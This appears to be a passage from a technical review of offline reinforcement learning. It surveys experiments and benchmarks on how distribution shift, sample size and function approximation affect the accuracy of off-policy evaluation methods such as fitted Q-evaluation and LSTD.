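*Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) studies evaluation without policy learning. The researchers trained an agent online in each of six simulated tasks and took its final policy as the target. They used the last hidden layer of the agent's value network as features for evaluation, so a linear function of these features should represent the target policy's values well. Every dataset contained the same one million samples from the target policy. The researchers added between 0.5 and 2 million samples from random behaviour to these, or one million from one of four weaker policies.

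They evaluated the target policy with linear FQE and with least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which solves directly for the fixed point that linear FQE approaches when it converges. For both methods, they reported results at the regularization strength that performed best against the true values, which an evaluator would not know in practice. The table gives LSTD's root-mean-square error over 100 states, averaged over five repetitions. The true values at those states average 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

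| Random samples added | Target policy's share | Error on Hopper | Error on Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 67% | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 50% | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 33% | 16.9 | 67.8 |

With a table, extra records can only raise the counts at the pairs the target policy visits. The density ratio also stays small, never exceeding 3 if the target policy's own records match its occupancy. The tabular variance formula therefore cannot account for the eightfold increase on Hopper. However, the random data also change the regression weights, which matter only when state-action pairs share parameters. The experiment thus comes close to isolating the error from function approximation, which depends on the shares of the data as well as the counts.

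The results for weaker policies were more erratic. FQE's error exceeded 1,000 in nine of the 24 combinations of task and added policy. On CartPole it was 6.6 with data from the best of the weaker policies, more than 1,000 with data from the second best, and 9.2 with data from the third best. FQE's error was smaller than the true gap between the target policy and the weaker one in only five of the 24 combinations, four of them on HalfCheetah. In the others, an evaluator could not have relied on the estimate to tell which policy was better.

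Wang and colleagues explain such jumps with an exact formula for linear FQE. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of the true Q-function, $\theta_0$ the starting guess, and $L$ the matrix that predicts the next step's features from the current ones by regression on the data. Without regularization, the error after $T$ rounds is

$$\theta_T-\theta^*=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\gamma L)^t\,e+(\gamma L)^T(\theta_0-\theta^*),$$

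where $e$ is the regression's response to noise in the recorded rewards and next states. More data shrink $e$. But if $\gamma L$ has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, its powers grow, and even a tiny $e$ eventually becomes a large error. Bellman completeness rules this out in the limit of unlimited data.

A strict limit on shift is also enough to keep the error from growing each round. The limit is that, in every direction, the average outer product of the next step's features under the target policy is at most $C$ times that of the data's features, with $C<1/\gamma^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this requires $C$ to be below about 1.02. With $C=1.1$, the bound lets the error grow by 3.8% per round, or about 43-fold in 100 rounds.

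A simulation in the same paper shows the error growing without any noise. It uses 100 features, $\gamma=0.99$, and either 100 or 200 data points. All features are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and rewards are set so that the true Q-function is exactly linear. The error grew exponentially with the number of rounds in both cases, but much more slowly with 200 points. This growth is an effect of small samples. The current and next features are independent, so $L$ tends to zero as the number of points grows, and FQE would converge with enough data. The robot tasks had a million samples or more, so the same explanation is much less likely there.

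The main experiment did not scale up any mixture while keeping its proportions fixed, so it does not show how much of the error persists with more data. Its five repetitions also retrained the features, so the spread between them reflects differences in features as well as in data. Errors of opposite sign cannot cancel when squared errors are averaged over states, but they might cancel in the policy's overall value. Wang and colleagues note that importance sampling with correct weights would have worked well here, because at least a third of the trajectories came from the target policy.

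### Removing sampling error with exact backups

In a small enough process, a researcher can compute every backup exactly and add sources of error one at a time. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, 2019) did this in eight tabular environments, including grid worlds and coarse versions of standard control tasks. Their exact version of fitted Q-iteration, which takes the maximum over next actions, uses the true rewards and transitions to compute the backup at every state-action pair, then fits a network to those backups. The remaining errors come from the network and from how the fit weights the pairs. Another version replaces the exact backups with averages over sampled transitions.

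With exact backups, small networks ended up well short of the best function they could represent, while large networks fell short by much less. Divergence like that in the earlier two-state example was rare in these environments, occurring in 0.9% of the experiments with function approximation. With sampled backups and a large network, more samples gave better policies. Large networks overfitted more than small ones but still did better, because the error from a restrictive function class was larger than the extra sampling error.

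Fu, Kumar and colleagues report that distribution shift, which they define as the change in the regression weights from one iteration to the next, had little correlation with performance. A fixed dataset has no such shift because each state-action pair's share of the data stays the same, so the finding does not apply to a mismatch between the dataset and the target policy's occupancy. The exact experiments also included every state-action pair.

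In their comparison of weightings, weights spread widely over state-action pairs generally led to better policies than weights concentrated on the pairs the current policy visits. With sampled data, training on a buffer of old transitions from many policies gave a lower error on the current policy's distribution than training on fresh data from that policy. The variety of the data therefore mattered more in that test than a close match to the current policy's distribution.

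Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, tested two offline algorithms while controlling how the datasets were generated. They found that widely spread data suited offline learning, and that the best datasets combined diversity with some closeness to the optimal policy.

Both studies trained policies, where wide coverage has an extra benefit because the learner needs data on every action it might choose. Evaluating one fixed policy needs data only where that policy goes, and Wang and colleagues' random samples harmed evaluation. The two sets of results are compatible, but it would be a mistake to apply the advice about diverse data to evaluation without checking the function class.

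### Benchmarks with controlled and uncontrolled shift

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) presents DOPE, a benchmark with both favourable and unfavourable data. In one half, offline algorithms trained the target policies on the same data that the evaluator receives, which came from whole training runs with broad coverage. In the other half, the target policies came from separate online training, and the data came from sources such as random exploration, human demonstrations and single trained policies.

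The effect of shift is easier to isolate within DOPE's second half than by comparing the two halves. For each of four simulated robots, the second half provides five datasets of a million transitions, from random to expert behaviour, and uses the same 11 target policies with all five. Changing the dataset therefore changes the shift but not the sample size or the targets. A comparison between the halves would also reflect differences in tasks and in dataset sizes, which run from 40,000 to 3 million transitions in the first half and from 5,000 to 4 million in the second. The first half also has a selection problem, since its target policies depend on the evaluation data.

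An earlier study, *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), estimated the values of many offline-trained policies and found that how well the estimates ranked the policies depended on the learning algorithm. For two algorithms that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, the rank correlation between estimated and true values was above 0.9 on most tasks. For D4PG, which has no such constraint, the correlation was quite low on the hardest locomotion tasks. Distribution shift is the obvious explanation, but the spread of true values also differs between algorithms, and policies with similar values are harder to rank.

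*NeoRL* (2021) applied FQE to policies trained on datasets of different sizes and found that a larger dataset did not guarantee a better ranking. On Walker2d with low-quality data, the policy that FQE ranked highest had a true score of 0.057 with 99 trajectories and 0.020 with 999, while the candidates averaged 0.324 and 0.362. With 9,999 trajectories of high-quality data, the top-ranked policy scored 0.006 against an average of 0.392. The candidates changed with the dataset, so these results don't show how the error of one fixed evaluation changes with more data.

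The benchmark by Voloshin and colleagues gives the experimenter the most control. It compares 33 evaluation methods in eight environments, with fixed target policies and adjustable dataset sizes, horizons and behaviour policies. Every behaviour policy gives positive probability to every action the target policy takes. In a grid world with a table of values, the error rose with the mismatch between the policies and fell with the number of trajectories, as the product form predicts. Because that grid world is deterministic, more data reduced the error by filling in missing state-action pairs, not by averaging noise. FQE was among the best methods when data were scarce.

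They also compared the effects of a longer horizon and a larger gap between the policies. They measured mismatch by $\rho^T$, where $\rho$ is the largest ratio of action probabilities and $T$ is the number of steps. Starting from a short horizon and similar policies, they raised $\rho^T$ to the same value in two ways. Lengthening the horizon made accuracy about 10 times worse, and moving the policies further apart made it about 100 times worse.

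Settings with the same $\rho^T$ can, however, have different density ratios. In the earlier example with one state and two actions, a behaviour policy that takes the target action half the time has a density ratio of 2 and reaches $\rho^T=256$ after eight steps. One that takes it a quarter of the time has a density ratio of 4 and reaches 256 after four steps. For a method that pools transitions, the change in policies is therefore the larger shift, so it is unsurprising that it does more damage.

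Enduro, an Atari racing game with 1,000 steps per episode, was at the other extreme. No method that directly fits a value function or model convincingly beat the average return in the data, an estimate that ignores the target policy.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, analyse how much data an evaluation with neural networks needs. Their method estimates the whole probability distribution of the return. Each backup uses a separate part of the data to fit a neural network regression that takes the quantile level as an input. They prove that this takes the same sample size that conventional methods need to estimate the mean alone. In their experiments, the method also gave more precise and robust value estimates than standard methods.

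A more precise estimate could come from smaller sampling error or from a function class that represents the backups better, and comparing methods does not show which. Kuang and colleagues also refit the network at each backup, whereas Wang and colleagues used a fixed linear class on pre-trained features. A flexible network can come closer to Bellman completeness.

*STITCH-OPE* (2025) varies the shift while keeping the target policy fixed. It compares a new method with FQE, importance sampling, density-ratio estimation and others on the standard robot datasets, using ten target policies of varying ability per task and $\gamma=0.99$. It runs each older method on every pairing of a behaviour dataset and a target policy, with five random seeds, and gets the true values by running the policies in the simulator. Changing the dataset for a given target policy changes the shift, but it also changes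 the coverage, because the datasets come from different behaviour policies. These comparisons also don't measure how the error would change with more records from the same behaviour policy.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* varies sample size and shift separately, but this 2025 work studies single-step decisions. Its synthetic problem has 1,000-dimensional contexts, 100 actions and a parameter that moves the target policy away from the behaviour policy. An estimator that weights records by how much more likely their outcomes are under the target policy than under the behaviour policy beat the alternatives most clearly with few evaluation records, and its relative advantage grew with the shift. With one step there is no next value to back up, so the experiment tests the effect of large weights but not the repeated errors that make long horizons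 difficult.

To show whether the error keeps falling or levels off, an experiment would have to use a task with random transitions and keep the evaluation of a clearly shifted policy fixed while varying the sample size widely. The CartPole test of occupancy weighting used a single dataset size, and Wang and colleagues tested each mixture at only one size.
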